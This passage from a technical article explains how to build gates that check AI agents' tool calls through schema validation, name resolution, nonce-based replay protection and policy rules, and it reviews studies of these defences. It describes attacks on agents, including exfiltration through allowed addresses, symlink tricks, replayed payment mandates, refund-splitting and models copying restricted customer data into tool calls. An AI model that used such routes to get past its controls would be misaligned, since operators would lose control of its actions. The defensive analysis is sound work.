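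The gate also can't determine from the text whether constrained decoding was on. Someone may have switched to a model that doesn't support it, or updated the schema on one side only. An attacker who has taken over the agent's program can write requests without using the model. Constrained decoders may support only part of the schema language, and AWS leaves the validation of relationships between fields to the application.

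A complete, correctly formed request can still contain the wrong values. With the decoder in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), every output satisfied its schema, but the benchmark's scorer rejected some calls because their arguments differed from the correct ones.

Strict definitions can introduce errors. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a model restricted to a list of ten tool names may lose the option of calling none of them. A customer who writes only to say thank you could then trigger a correctly formatted refund request. Developers can prevent this by including "no action" in the list.

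### Returning errors instead of repairing them

If the gate repairs a request that fails validation, it executes an action that the agent didn't propose. This applies even to repairs that take a few lines of code and let more requests through, such as stripping a currency sign, converting text to a number, dropping an unknown field or adding a missing bracket.

Suppose the model writes the amount as "180,00", as many Europeans would. Code that removes commas as thousands separators turns this into 18000. If a length limit cuts the amount off after "18", code that closes the open quotation mark and brackets produces an $18 refund. Dropping unknown fields is riskier still. If an agent adds `"preview": true` to request a trial run, dropping that field turns the request into one for a real payment.

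Software can also alter calls by accident. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 commands that coding agents had run on Windows in 261 sessions at one company. They replayed the commands through the software between the model and the program, using a stand-in program that only reported what it received. The Bash tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 12.0% of the commands that contained embedded blocks of text, pairs of backslashes or at least 1,000 characters. It merged the backslashes or cut the command short. In 80.7% of the cases with merged backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error.

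These commands are the most exposed to such changes. Across all recorded commands from both agents studied, the share was about 2.5%. On Linux, commands passed directly to the shell as an argument all arrived unchanged. The problem therefore depends on the intermediate software, and a gate has to check the action in the form that reaches the executor. Yang and colleagues' remedy is to deliver each command in a form that the intermediate software doesn't interpret, or to refuse it.

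The alternative to repair is to reject the request and tell the agent why. Caldeira demonstrates this with the bank transfer tool, sending a $12,500 transfer without its approval code by two routes. One had a loose schema and returned only "transfer rejected", and the agent did not try again. The other named the missing field, and the agent copied the code from its instructions and succeeded on the second try. Neither route recorded the invalid transfer. The demonstration covered only one case, and Caldeira left the code out on purpose because a capable model often includes it the first time.

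Models can also learn to use such messages. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) creates training examples by corrupting the arguments of a correct call, then adding a structured error, a diagnosis, and finally the original call.

The error message has to identify the real fault. Yang and colleagues found 426 commands that had failed with a parsing error, and in 306 of them the agent's text was valid until other software changed it. The errors pointed to the agents' own text, so the agents had reason to rewrite correct commands. But AWS advises removing internal details such as stack traces, which an attacker could use to probe the system. An error message such as "Amount must have two decimal places" is specific enough to act on and reveals little about the system.

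An agent may also respond to "approval code required" by making up a code. Caldeira's agent is allowed to copy a code but not to invent one, and he notes that a production system would verify the approval on the server. The schema check can only establish that a code is present, so the policy check has to establish that it is genuine. Every corrected request is a new proposed action that starts again from parsing. The agent should get only a few attempts, and none should be identical to one that has already failed.

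### Names and the objects behind them

For agents that work with files and programs, the step equivalent to replacing 7731 with `order/5b21` determines what is being checked. A file path is a name, and if it leads through a link, the operating system may open a file somewhere else. A command is also a kind of name, because its options can change what it does. For example, a command that normally only displays information may write a file when given a certain option.

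Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many attacks on coding agents to checks that approve a name before a later step maps it to a different object. His system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), resolves each name to an object before deciding whether to allow the action. The agent runs in a sandbox and can reach files, programs and the network only through a separate program called the broker, which also uses timestamps and nonces to refuse old or repeated requests.

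When the agent asks for a file, the broker follows any links as the operating system would and applies its rules to the resulting path. It also records the file's internal identification number. When it later opens the file, it checks the number again and stops if it has changed. For web requests, the broker parses the address once and uses that parsed version both to decide whether to allow the request and to connect.

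Programs are harder to check, because no list of forbidden options can cover everything a large program might do. The broker therefore filters the options and runs each program in a sandbox built from the same file rules. If an action needs approval, the reviewer sees the resolved object, so a request to read an innocent-looking path that resolves to the password file appears as a request to read the password file.

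Commey tested the system with 74 scripted attacks, assuming that the attacker already had full control of the agent. Ten of the attacks reproduced the mechanisms of publicly disclosed incidents. After each attack, he checked the actual outcome, such as whether a secret had reached a server. He also ran 46 ordinary operations and seven longer workflows.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded (of 74) | Attacks held for review | Operations completed (of 46) | Workflows completed (of 7) |
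|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

Both successful attacks disguised a secret and sent it to an address that the policy allowed. Resolving the address doesn't help against such attacks, because the name matches the object it refers to.

Resolution accounts for only part of the drop from 56 to 2. When Commey removed only the step that classifies files by what they resolve to, five more attacks succeeded. Removing the approval requirement let 18 more through, and removing the sandbox around the agent let through all ten attacks that bypassed the broker. The 14 attacks held for review count as contained only if the reviewer would refuse them, and Commey didn't study how accurately reviewers decide.

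Nearly half of the workflows failed, a less encouraging utility result than the 43 of 46. They failed partly because ZTAC forbids programs from starting other programs, which software builds often need to do. The test used one small Python project, and Commey designed both the system and the attacks. He also approximated commercial sandboxes instead of running them, so the 56 doesn't measure any particular product.

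Commey's own mistakes are some of the best evidence that the gap between a name and the object it refers to is easy to overlook. Of the eight flaws he found in ZTAC while building the tests, seven were gaps of this kind. In one early version, an approval covered only the wording of the request. After a reviewer approved reading a harmless file through a link, the agent could point the link at a secret file and use the same approval. Commey fixed this by binding the approval to the file the link resolved to.

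The same approach protects the refund. If the shop's tool accepted "the customer's current card" as a destination, someone could change the card on file after the checks had passed and redirect the refund. The canonical form instead contains `payment/90c4`, which refers to the original payment even if the card on file changes.

### A valid request for the wrong amount

The $180 refund passes every step of the schema check, and its canonical form records exactly what the agent proposed, including the mistake.

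Other studies find the same limit. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave a model either written documentation or formal schemas for the same tools. With schemas, the model misused the interface less often but chose wrong actions just as often. The pilot was small and used a single local model, which completed no task in any condition, so it is weak evidence on its own.

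Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, asked five model configurations to prepare product offers using invented customer profiles. Each request came with a memo claiming that the offer had to include details such as age and income. In 40 of the 90 sessions whose instructions restricted the use of those details, the models copied them into the tool's arguments. The calls could still be valid in form because the format had a place for the data. A narrower schema helps in such cases. The refund tool, for example, has no free-text field that could hold a customer's income. But a fixed schema can't include the $140 limit, which depends on the order and its earlier refunds.

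## Nonces, timestamps and protection against replay

A digest reveals any change to a proposed action, but an exact copy has the same digest as the original. Suppose a $20 refund on order 7731 is correct, and the shop can still refund $140 on that order. If the gate receives the request seven times, every copy is well formed and fits within the remaining balance, so the customer gets $140 instead of $20. Submitting a once-valid request again is called a *replay*. The freshness check has to catch replays, because the policy check would not reject any request before the eighth.

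Signing the request doesn't prevent replay. The program that runs the agent can attach a *digital signature*, a value computed from the request with a secret key. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed exactly these characters. A replayed copy has the same characters and signature, so it is equally valid.

### Why agents repeat requests

Many replays involve no attacker. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) examines the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which a signed *mandate* authorizes an agent to pay while the user is away. Lan and colleagues expect agents to resend a mandate when a call fails or its outcome is unclear, and when several workers run in parallel. Someone debugging the system may also rerun recorded requests, and an attacker may copy a mandate from a log. Mandates expire, but by their reading,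 the AP2 specification doesn't require anyone to refuse a mandate that is reused before it expires.

Restarts have the same effect. If an agent's program saves its progress once a minute and crashes just after sending a refund, it resumes from a point before it sent the refund.

A repeated request can also do something different the second time. MIT's *replay cache*, a documentation page for the login system Kerberos, gives the example "delete first message in mailbox". The second copy deletes the next message, which is now first.

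### From Needham and Schroeder to Kerberos

In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, Needham and Schroeder (1978) assumed an intruder who can copy, alter and resend anything on the network. In their first protocol, two parties, A and B, want to talk in private, and each shares a secret key with a trusted server.

1. A sends the server both names and a nonce, which the paper glosses as "used only once".
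2. The server returns the nonce, B's name and a new conversation key, all encrypted for A. It adds a package encrypted for B, which contains the conversation key and A's name.
3. A forwards the package to B.
4. B encrypts a nonce of its own with the conversation key and sends it to A.
5. A returns that nonce minus one, encrypted with the same key.

A's nonce prevents an intruder from answering with an old reply from the server. The package B receives in step 3 could still be a recording, and to rule this out from the package alone, B would have to remember indefinitely every key that A had used. Steps 4 and 5 avoid this by using a *challenge* that only someone who knows the conversation key can answer.

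Answering the challenge proves knowledge of the key, but the key may be old. *Timestamps in key distribution protocols* (Denning and Sacco, 1981) considers what happens when a conversation key leaks. An intruder who has the leaked key and a recording of step 3 can replay the package and answer B's challenge. *Authentication Revisited* summarizes the criticism by noting that the intruder could pretend to be A indefinitely.

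Denning and Sacco's remedy was to put a timestamp in the package, which also made the two-step challenge unnecessary. The Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key* lists the three messages that remain. But if B checks only the timestamp, it will accept a second copy of the last message that arrives soon enough.

Needham and Schroeder had already described a way to close that gap in the electronic mail section of their 1978 paper. Mail can't use a challenge because the sender may be offline when the message arrives, so each message carries a timestamp instead. The recipient records the sender and timestamp of every message received. It rejects a message if that pair is already recorded or the timestamp is older than an interval T, and it discards records older than T. T has to cover both the delivery time and the difference between the two clocks. Needham and Schroeder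 avoided timestamps elsewhere because they didn't want to depend on a reliable clock for the whole network.

Kerberos, which descends from the 1978 protocol, combines timestamps with such a register. Under the original standard, as reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, a server compares the client's name, its own name and the time, down to the microsecond, with those of recent requests, and rejects the request if all three match. It must remember every request within the allowed difference between clocks, known as the *clock skew*. *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman and Hartman, 2005) replaced that standard but kept the requirement. According to a passage quoted in K5Wiki's *replay cache collision avoidance*, a server must use a replay cache unless it has another suitable protection, such as a challenge. In MIT's version of Kerberos, the cache covers five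 minutes.

Kerberos detects replayed requests by their timestamps, so the timestamp also serves as the nonce. *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces* (Neuman and Stubblebine, 1993) discusses security concerns about this practice. *non-KDC replay cache problems?* (Williams, 2008) reports that Windows clients could give several requests begun within one second the same timestamp, down to the microsecond, so servers mistook legitimate requests for replays. Agents with parallel workers would have the same problem, so their programs should generate a separate random nonce of, say, 128 bits, which makes an accidental match too unlikely to matter.

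### The freshness check step by step

The modern check uses the same parts. Let *D* be the greatest age the gate accepts and *e* the furthest a timestamp may lie in the future:

```
freshness(request):
    now = clock()
    if the signature is not valid over
       (digest, context, timestamp, nonce):       return REJECT
    if context != this gate's own context:        return REJECT
    if timestamp < now - D:                       return REJECT  # too old
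    if timestamp > now + e:                       return REJECT  # in the future
    if not store.set_if_absent(agent + nonce,
                keep_until = timestamp + D):      return REJECT  # seen before
    return ALLOW
```

The signature has to cover all four items. If it left out the nonce, an attacker could attach a new nonce to an old request. The gate computes the digest itself from the canonical form, so the agent's program has to sign that same form. The program can build the form with the same code or receive it from the schema check.

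The *context* specifies where and for whom the request is valid, such as the live shop rather than the test system, this agent and this customer's session. The gate compares the signed values with those from its own configuration and the authenticated connection. Without this check, an attacker could take a request signed for the test system and submit it to the live one. MIT's documentation describes the same danger in Kerberos, where two services that share a name may each accept a message intended for the other.

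Two computers' clocks never match exactly, so a timestamp slightly in the future may only mean that the sender's clock is fast. Microsoft's *Controlling for Clock Skew* therefore treats a creation time as in the future only if it is later than the local time plus the allowed skew, which is the test against *e* above.

The validator checks and records the nonce only after verifying the signature. Otherwise, someone without a valid key could fill the nonce store with junk or use up a nonce before the real request arrived. Each entry in the store includes the agent's identity, so two agents that choose the same nonce don't block each other.

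`set_if_absent` must be *atomic*, meaning that the store looks up the nonce and records it in one indivisible operation. If these were separate operations, two copies of the gate could each look up the same nonce, find nothing, record it and allow the refund. If the operation is atomic, one copy allows the refund and the other rejects it. This works only if all copies of the gate share a consistent store, since two stores that synchronize later would each accept the request once.

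### How long to remember a nonce

With timestamps alone, a retry loop could send the $20 refund seven times within 30 seconds, and all seven copies would pass the freshness check. A smaller *D* gives the loop less time but also rejects legitimate requests that wait in a queue.

Nonces alone would let the gate reject every replayed request, but it would have to store every nonce indefinitely. At 200 requests a second, that would add 17.28 million nonces a day. The MIT course report *Replay Prevention in Authentication Systems* explains that timestamps keep the cache from growing without limit, because a server can discard the record of any message it would now reject as old.

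The required retention follows from the two time tests. The gate accepts a request with timestamp *s* from *s* − *e* until *s* + *D*, so it has to keep the nonce until *s* + *D*. If the gate accepts the request at time *t*, the timestamp is at most *t* + *e*. Therefore

*s* + *D* ≤ *t* + *D* + *e*,

and the nonce has to last at most *D* + *e* after acceptance. With *D* = 30 s and *e* = 1 s, a request stamped 12:00:01 may arrive at 12:00:00 and remains valid until 12:00:31. If the gate deleted the nonce after 30 seconds, a copy could get through in the final second. At 200 requests a second, the store holds at most

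200 × (30 + 1) = 6,200 entries.

A replayed copy can still get through if the program pauses briefly between the age test and the nonce check. The copy passes the age test just before *s* + *D*, the store deletes the original nonce during the pause, and `set_if_absent` then succeeds. Keeping each nonce for one more second prevents this, because the gate already discards any verdict that takes longer than 500 ms. The extra second adds 200 entries to the store.

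The case for deleting old nonces depends on volume. A system that handles 10,000 actions a day produces 3.65 million nonces a year, which an ordinary database can keep permanently. If it keeps them all, it would depend much less on accurate clocks to stop replays, but it would still need timestamps to reject a request stuck in a queue since yesterday.

### A verifier for agent payments

Lan and colleagues put a verifier between agents and the merchant's payment system. The verifier checks the mandate's signature and age, then compares a digest of the context with the digest in the mandate. The context consists of at least the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted scope. Finally, the verifier records the nonce with an atomic set-if-absent. Failure at any step leads to rejection.

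Their printed pseudocode, Algorithm 1, has a gap. It rejects a mandate whose age exceeds the window, but it has no test for timestamps in the future, and it deletes each nonce one window after acceptance. Take the 60-second window that the paper discusses and a mandate stamped 12:00:40 that arrives at 12:00:00:

| Time | Event under Algorithm 1 as printed |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The mandate's age is −40 s, so it passes, and the verifier records its nonce |
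| 12:01:00 | The nonce record expires |
| 12:01:10 | A copy arrives with an age of 30 s, the registry has no record of it, and the verifier accepts it |
| 12:01:40 | The mandate finally becomes too old |

A mandate stamped an hour ahead could be accepted about once a minute for an hour. This can happen only if the signer's clock is fast or the attacker controls the signer's key, because an attacker who only copies mandates can't change the timestamp without invalidating the signature. Rejecting timestamps more than *e* ahead and keeping nonces for *D* + *e* prevents these replays.

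This analysis is based on the pseudocode, and the software may differ. The paper warns that a verifier whose clock lags may wrongly reject valid mandates. Under Algorithm 1, however, those mandates would pass, because a lagging clock makes them look younger. The warning makes sense only if the software also rejects future timestamps. The paper suggests tolerating clock differences of ±5 seconds. If the verifier applies that tolerance on both sides of a 60-second window, it has to keep nonces for 70 seconds.

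In the simulation, a baseline verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of the attacks, while the full verifier stopped all of them without rejecting legitimate requests. The results for partial versions are more informative:

| Verifier | Same mandate again, same context | Same mandate in another context | Mandate redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
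| With context check | Accepted | Stopped | Stopped |
| With nonce check | Stopped | Accepted | Accepted |
| With both | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

A nonce only prevents a mandate from being used twice. If an attacker redirects an unused mandate to another merchant, the nonce is still new, so only the context check can detect the change.

The scores of 0% and 100% follow almost entirely from the design. The baseline has no rule against any of the attacks, and Lan and colleagues attribute the perfect score to deterministic rules. However, the simulation gives some support to the claim that the atomic operation still works when many requests arrive at once.

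The latency figures are less certain. The average was about 3.8 ms at 10,000 transactions a second. In a separate breakdown, signature verification took about 2.5 ms, the nonce registry 1.0 ms and the context check 0.2 ms. These values barely changed between 100 and 10,000 requests a second, which is more typical of fixed delays in a simulation than of a loaded server. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, puts verification of one common type of signature at under 0.1 ms. Even a few milliseconds are negligible compared with the seconds a model may take to write a request.

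The paper also understates how much a busy registry has to store. It reports that memory levels off at about 12 MB and concludes that storage depends on peak concurrency. But each test lasted only 10 seconds, so at 10,000 requests a second the registry never held more than 100,000 nonces, however long the window. In continuous operation, a 60-second window would hold 600,000 nonces, which at the same 120 bytes each would take up 72 MB instead of the "several megabytes" that the paper expects. Storage therefore depends on the request rate multiplied by the length of the window, though a server can easily hold 72 MB.

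### Other ways to limit replay

Commey's broker for coding agents accepts requests that are up to 30 seconds old or timestamped up to 1 second in the future. It logs each request's nonce and waits for the log to reach disk before accepting the request. The median request that did nothing took 4.0 ms, so saving nonces to disk doesn't have to be slow.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses a 300-second window and records nonces with an atomic set-if-absent in a store that all copies of the gateway share. If the window extends 300 seconds in both directions, the store has to keep nonces for 600 seconds. The signature on each user message to the agent covers the user, the session, a digest of the content, the nonce and the timestamp, but a tool call only has to cite the latest verified message. If one customer message leads the agent to send the same refund twice, both calls cite a valid message,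 and the nonce doesn't distinguish them. The gateway's rate limits would restrict how often this can happen.

Dalugoda's tokens record which person authorized a task and which agents passed it on. Each token is valid only in one session and expires after 24 hours by default, though Dalugoda advises lifetimes of minutes where security matters more. The design doesn't store used nonces, so anyone who steals a token can reuse it within that session until it expires. This is reasonable for a record that several agents need to present in turn, but the token can't serve as permission for a single refund.

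*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) includes a 128-bit nonce in each token but doesn't use it to reject repeats. Instead, the protocol gives each request a risk score and adds points when similar requests accumulate. In one test, the same request arrived ten times. The first three went to a person for review, the next three scored high enough to be denied, and a temporary block on the agent stopped the last four. When the requests varied slightly in the account they named, all ten went to review.

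This protection starts too late for payments. In another of Fernandez's tests, an agent sent 500 low-risk transfers of the same kind, and the protocol approved the first two before it began to escalate, so a second $20 refund would have gone through. A gate can use both counting and nonces. Counting catches repeated requests that nonces miss, since an agent with a valid key can sign each one with a new nonce.

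Fernandez's protocol also has a handshake in which the receiving system issues a challenge that can be used only once, within 30 seconds, and the agent signs it together with the request. The replay figures appear to describe the risk engine without this step, because with a working challenge the receiving system would have refused every copy. A challenge removes the need for synchronized clocks, as it did for Needham and Schroeder, but the gate has to keep track of outstanding challenges, and each action requires an extra exchange of messages. According to the course report, the main advantage of replay caches is that they need only a single exchange. For an agent that takes seconds to propose an action, the extra exchange adds relatively little delay.

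| Design | Time limit | Memory of earlier requests | What a repeat can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commey | 30 s old, 1 s ahead | Nonce log on disk | Nothing while the log is intact |
| Kodathala | 300 s | Nonces in a shared store | Pass as a second tool call under one message |
| Dalugoda | 24 hours by default | None | Pass within the same session |
| Fernandez, risk engine | Token expiry | Counts of similar requests | Pass until the score rises |

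### Restarts, wrong clocks and lost records

A gate that keeps its nonces only in memory loses them when it restarts, so every request from the last 30 seconds could run again. The original Kerberos standard requires a server in this position to reject all requests until the clock-skew interval has passed. With a window of 31 seconds and 200 requests a second, the gate would reject 6,200 requests.

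A shorter interruption is also safe if the clock is reliable. If the gate restarts at time *R*, any request it accepted earlier has a timestamp of at most *R* + *e*. The gate can therefore reject everything stamped at or before *R* + *e* and handle requests with later timestamps normally. Senders with accurate clocks then wait about a second. Commey's broker refuses requests signed before it started, and its log on disk catches replays of requests that were stamped up to a second ahead and arrived just before the restart.

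Both rules depend on the gate's clock. An IETF draft on clock synchronization in Kerberos explains that the replay cache covers only requests within the allowed skew, because the time test rejects all others. If someone sets the clock back an hour, hour-old requests pass the time test again, but the store has already deleted their nonces. The gate should save the latest time it has seen and reject every request while the clock is behind that time by more than a tiny correction.

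If the gate's clock jumps forward, the gate rejects correct requests because they all look old. The store may also delete nonces early, so used requests can become valid again when the clock is corrected. The safest recovery is to replace the signing keys, which invalidates every earlier request. If the sender's clock is wrong, the gate only has to reject the sender's requests and return an error that mentions the timestamp, so an operator knows what to fix.

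If the nonce store doesn't respond, the gate rejects the action. The store may have recorded the nonce before the connection broke, in which case the gate will also reject a resend with the same nonce, even though the action never ran. The sender then needs a new nonce.

An empty store that still responds is more dangerous, because it reports every nonce as new. This can happen when a backup takes over before receiving the latest entries, or when a cache deletes entries to free memory. Operators should turn off this deletion and have the store save each entry on more than one machine before it reports success. The gate can also place a permanent marker in the store and check for it in the same atomic operation as the nonce. If the marker is missing, the gate should reject the request and apply the restart rule. The marker can survive when only the newest entries are lost, so the gate should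 also apply the restart rule after a switch to a backup.

### Refusing a repeat or returning the first result

A nonce lets the gate reject a repeated request, but it doesn't give the agent the result of the first one. Suppose the shop pays a $20 refund and the confirmation gets lost. The agent's program resends the request, and the gate rejects it as a replay. The program still has no confirmation that the customer was paid. If it signs a new request with a new nonce, the freshness check allows it, and the customer may receive another $20.

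An *idempotency key* solves this problem. It labels the intended operation, such as "support ticket 5512, first refund", and stays the same across all attempts. The service that pays the refund stores the key with the result. If the key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without paying a second time. Each attempt gets a new nonce and timestamp, so the gate can distinguish a deliberate retry from a copied request.

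| Event | Nonce | Idempotency key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker or a network library resends the same request | Same | Same | The gate rejects it |
| The agent's program retries after a lost confirmation | New | Same | The service returns the first result |
| The customer is due a second $20 refund | New | New | The service pays |
| The model calls the tool again by mistake | New | Depends on who assigns it | Returns the first result or pays twice |

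In the last case, a program that creates a new key for every tool call gives the mistaken call a new key, and the shop pays twice. The key should come from the shop's record of the task, such as the support ticket and an entry for each refund due. The model shouldn't choose the key, since a model that fails to account for the first refund may also generate a new key for the second.

Lan and colleagues mention idempotency keys and nonce registries as alternative ways to enforce single use, and they describe their registry as providing idempotent execution. Apart from the gap in Algorithm 1, their verifier accepts each mandate only once, but it rejects a repeat with "Replay Detected" and can't return the original result.

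Idempotency keys also have to last much longer than nonces. The gate can delete a nonce after about 31 seconds because the signed request has expired by then. But an agent may resume an unfinished task the next morning and retry with a newly signed request, so the service should keep the key and its result for as long as a retry is possible, which could be days. It should also store the action's digest with the key. If the same key arrives with a $30 refund instead of $20, the service has to reject the request, because returning the old result would suggest the customer had received $30.

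## Policy checks against the current state

The $180 refund is well formed and new, so the schema and freshness checks both allow it. The policy check is the first to compare it with the shop's rules and records. It is a function of four inputs:

policy(principal, action, arguments, state) → allow, reject or hold.

The *principal* is whoever makes the request, here the support agent acting for one customer. The *action* is the tool, `issue_refund`, and the arguments come from the canonical form. The *state* is everything else the rules depend on at that moment, such as how much the shop has already refunded. The gate takes the principal from the authenticated connection and the state from the shop's own database, because an agent that could supply either could control the gate's decision.

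The function reads data but never writes any, and it doesn't call a language model, so the same inputs always give the same verdict. Reddy and colleagues define the rules in their airline experiment this way, but without the principal.

### A refund rule and its defaults

Developers often write policy rules in a separate language, so that someone can review or change a rule without touching the rest of the program. Two well-known policy languages are Cedar, from Amazon, and Rego, which is used by the open-source Open Policy Agent.

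Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to $200 automatically and holds larger refunds for a person. It also forbids refunds while a customer is disputing the charge with her bank, since the bank may return the money as well. In Rego, the policy could look like this:

```
package refunds

default verdict := "reject"

verdict := "allow" if {
    permitted
    not prohibited
    input.amount_cents <= 20000
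}

verdict := "hold" if {
    permitted
    not prohibited
    input.amount_cents > 20000
}

permitted if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.principal.role == "support_agent"
}

prohibited if data.orders[input.order].disputed == true
```

`input` is the request, with the amount converted to cents, and `data` is the shop's records. A rule applies only if every line inside its braces holds.

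The `default` line makes this policy *default deny*. It rejects a request if no rule produces a verdict, so a request to a tool that the policy never mentions fails. The two `not prohibited` lines make a prohibition override any permission, so someone who later adds a second `permitted` rule, say for supervisors, can't accidentally allow refunds on disputed orders.

The policy can still allow a refund when an attribute is missing. In Rego, a condition that refers to missing data is undefined, and a rule with an undefined condition doesn't apply. If the amount is missing, neither of the first two rules applies, and the default rejects the request. But if the order's record has no `disputed` field, the prohibition doesn't apply, `not prohibited` is true, and the policy allows the refund. The results differ because a permission depends on the amount, while only a prohibition depends on the dispute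 status.

The same thing happens in Datalog, the logic language that Palumbo and colleagues use, where any fact the engine can't derive counts as false. One of their rules denies a protected call unless an approval is on record, so a lost approval leads to a denial. Another denies an outgoing email if it contains sensitive data, so the email goes out if nobody has labelled the file as sensitive. The remedy is to rewrite each such prohibition as a condition for permission. In the refund policy, `permitted` should require `disputed == false`, which a missing field can't satisfy.

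Agent monitors differ in whether they deny by default. *Agenra* denies by default for its rules on where data may flow. Palumbo and colleagues leave the default to whoever deploys their system, and in the airline experiment a call goes ahead if no rule rejects it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that run shell commands. The monitor supports either default, but the paper's sample policies allow anything that no rule covers.

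Allowing actions by default is easier to defend for shell commands than for refunds. A refund tool takes four arguments, and a shop can list every case it wants to permit. A coding agent may read and write thousands of files in ways nobody listed. Sistla and colleagues mention that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, which restricts what programs on a Linux computer may do. But with an allow default, whoever writes the policy has to think of every harmful action in advance.

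The policy language is useful where several teams write rules, because one policy can `require` another, and an action must then pass both. A policy can also `grant` another policy's permissions, which take effect only when none of the granting policy's own rules applies. If the support team's policy requires the finance team's, the support team's rules cannot override a finance prohibition.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

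The Rego policy allows the $180 refund because the amount is below $200, the agent has the right role, and nobody has disputed the charge. The rule on the amount checks each call separately.

To catch the error, `permitted` has to read the order's record:

```
permitted if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.principal.role == "support_agent"
    order := data.orders[input.order]
    order.disputed == false
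    order.refunded_cents + input.amount_cents <= order.price_cents
}
```

Now the policy adds $180 to the $100 already refunded, compares the $280 total with the $240 price and rejects the request. It also rejects the request if `refunded_cents` is missing.

The balance is a single number that the shop already stores, but other rules need a history of the agent's actions. On a $400 order with no refunds so far, a $300 refund would go to a person, but the agent could instead issue two $150 refunds, each below the $200 limit and within the order's balance. To prevent this, the policy has to apply the limit to the sum of all automatic refunds on the order. The first $150 refund then passes, and the second goes to a person because it brings the sum to $300.

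A system that enforces this kind of budget must decide when to count an action. Agenra's monitor deducts from a quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, because a failed call may still have had an effect. In *Agenra*'s main example, an agent may email a report to Alice once. If the mail service returns an error, the agent can't try again, even if no email went out. For refunds, this rule would sometimes leave a customer waiting for a person to sort out a failed payment, which is better than paying her twice.

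Budgets also make policies harder to change. In another of *Agenra*'s examples, an agent is allowed to delete objects A and B once each. The monitor checks the permission to delete B first, then the permission to delete A. Suppose someone widens the first permission to cover either object. If the agent then deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. Deleting A and then B used to work but now fails, even though the change only widened a permission. The agent can also now delete A twice, which nobody intended.

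The paper tests such changes by trying to match every use of the old permissions with a use of the new ones. On 51 changes written to evaluate the test, it certified all 21 that kept existing tasks working and none of the 30 that broke one. Passing the test doesn't establish that a change is safe. For example, raising Alice's quota from one email to two passes because it breaks no existing task, but it permits a second email.

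A history can also show whether a required step took place. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a group of agents that look up drug side effects in a US government database. Each agent needed a new approval from a supervisor for each session. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorized requests in 15 trials. Enforcement reduced this to zero, and all 15 final answers were still correct. Blocked agents had to get approval and retry, which raised the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. In a second application, a coding agent could publish its changes only after security scans had covered every recent edit.

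The most demanding rules track data as it moves. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, overwrites the report with a confidential inventory, and then runs the same upload command again. The monitor has to allow the first upload and block the second. It attaches a sensitivity label to each file and copies the label whenever data moves, so the report becomes sensitive once it contains the inventory. The agent can't evade the check by going through temporary files, because each copy carries the label.

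Keeping such a history takes little computing time. With 32 agents running at once, the monitor built by Palumbo and colleagues took a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision, or 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. But the history must be complete. Their monitor records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action, and waits until that record is up to date before deciding. It can miss an attack if the record leaves out one of these links, and can block legitimate work if the record includes unnecessary ones.

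Policy checks can block a lot of legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. They compared a policy that bars consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the agent's context with one that traces where each argument came from. All the configurations below also repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence built into the benchmark.

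| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| No consequential action after untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Rules on the origin of each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Tracing individual arguments recovered more than half the tasks lost under the cruder policy, with only a small drop in security. The agent still completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it did without a policy. A refund gate avoids most of this loss because it needs only a few numbers from its own database and doesn't have to trace what influenced the agent.

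### The airline experiment

Blocking an action can also help an agent finish its task. The best evidence is the airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues, which used part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agent has the airline's policy in its instructions, but its booking tools don't enforce it. For example, the cancellation tool cancels any booking that exists, even if the fare rules forbid it.

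The main run covered all 50 airline tasks five times each, with gpt-4o-mini as the agent and gpt-4.1 simulating the customer. Without checks, the agent succeeded in 74 of 250 attempts (29.6%). In 78% of the failures, the database ended up in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error, so neither the agent nor an operator reading the transcript had a clear sign of trouble.

Reddy and colleagues then added four read-only rules. They allow a cancellation only if the fare, timing, insurance and flight status permit it, check changes to baggage against the passenger's allowance, forbid changes to the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before changing it. A rejected call returns a reason, and the agent can try something else. (A crashed rule lets the call through.)

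With the rules in place, the agent succeeded in 105 attempts, or 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). In a second run with 15 new attempts per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, a gain of 12.3 points. The agent also became more consistent, as its chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

Most of the gain came from tasks in which a rule had blocked an action, as would be expected if the rules caused the gain. Success on those 26 tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

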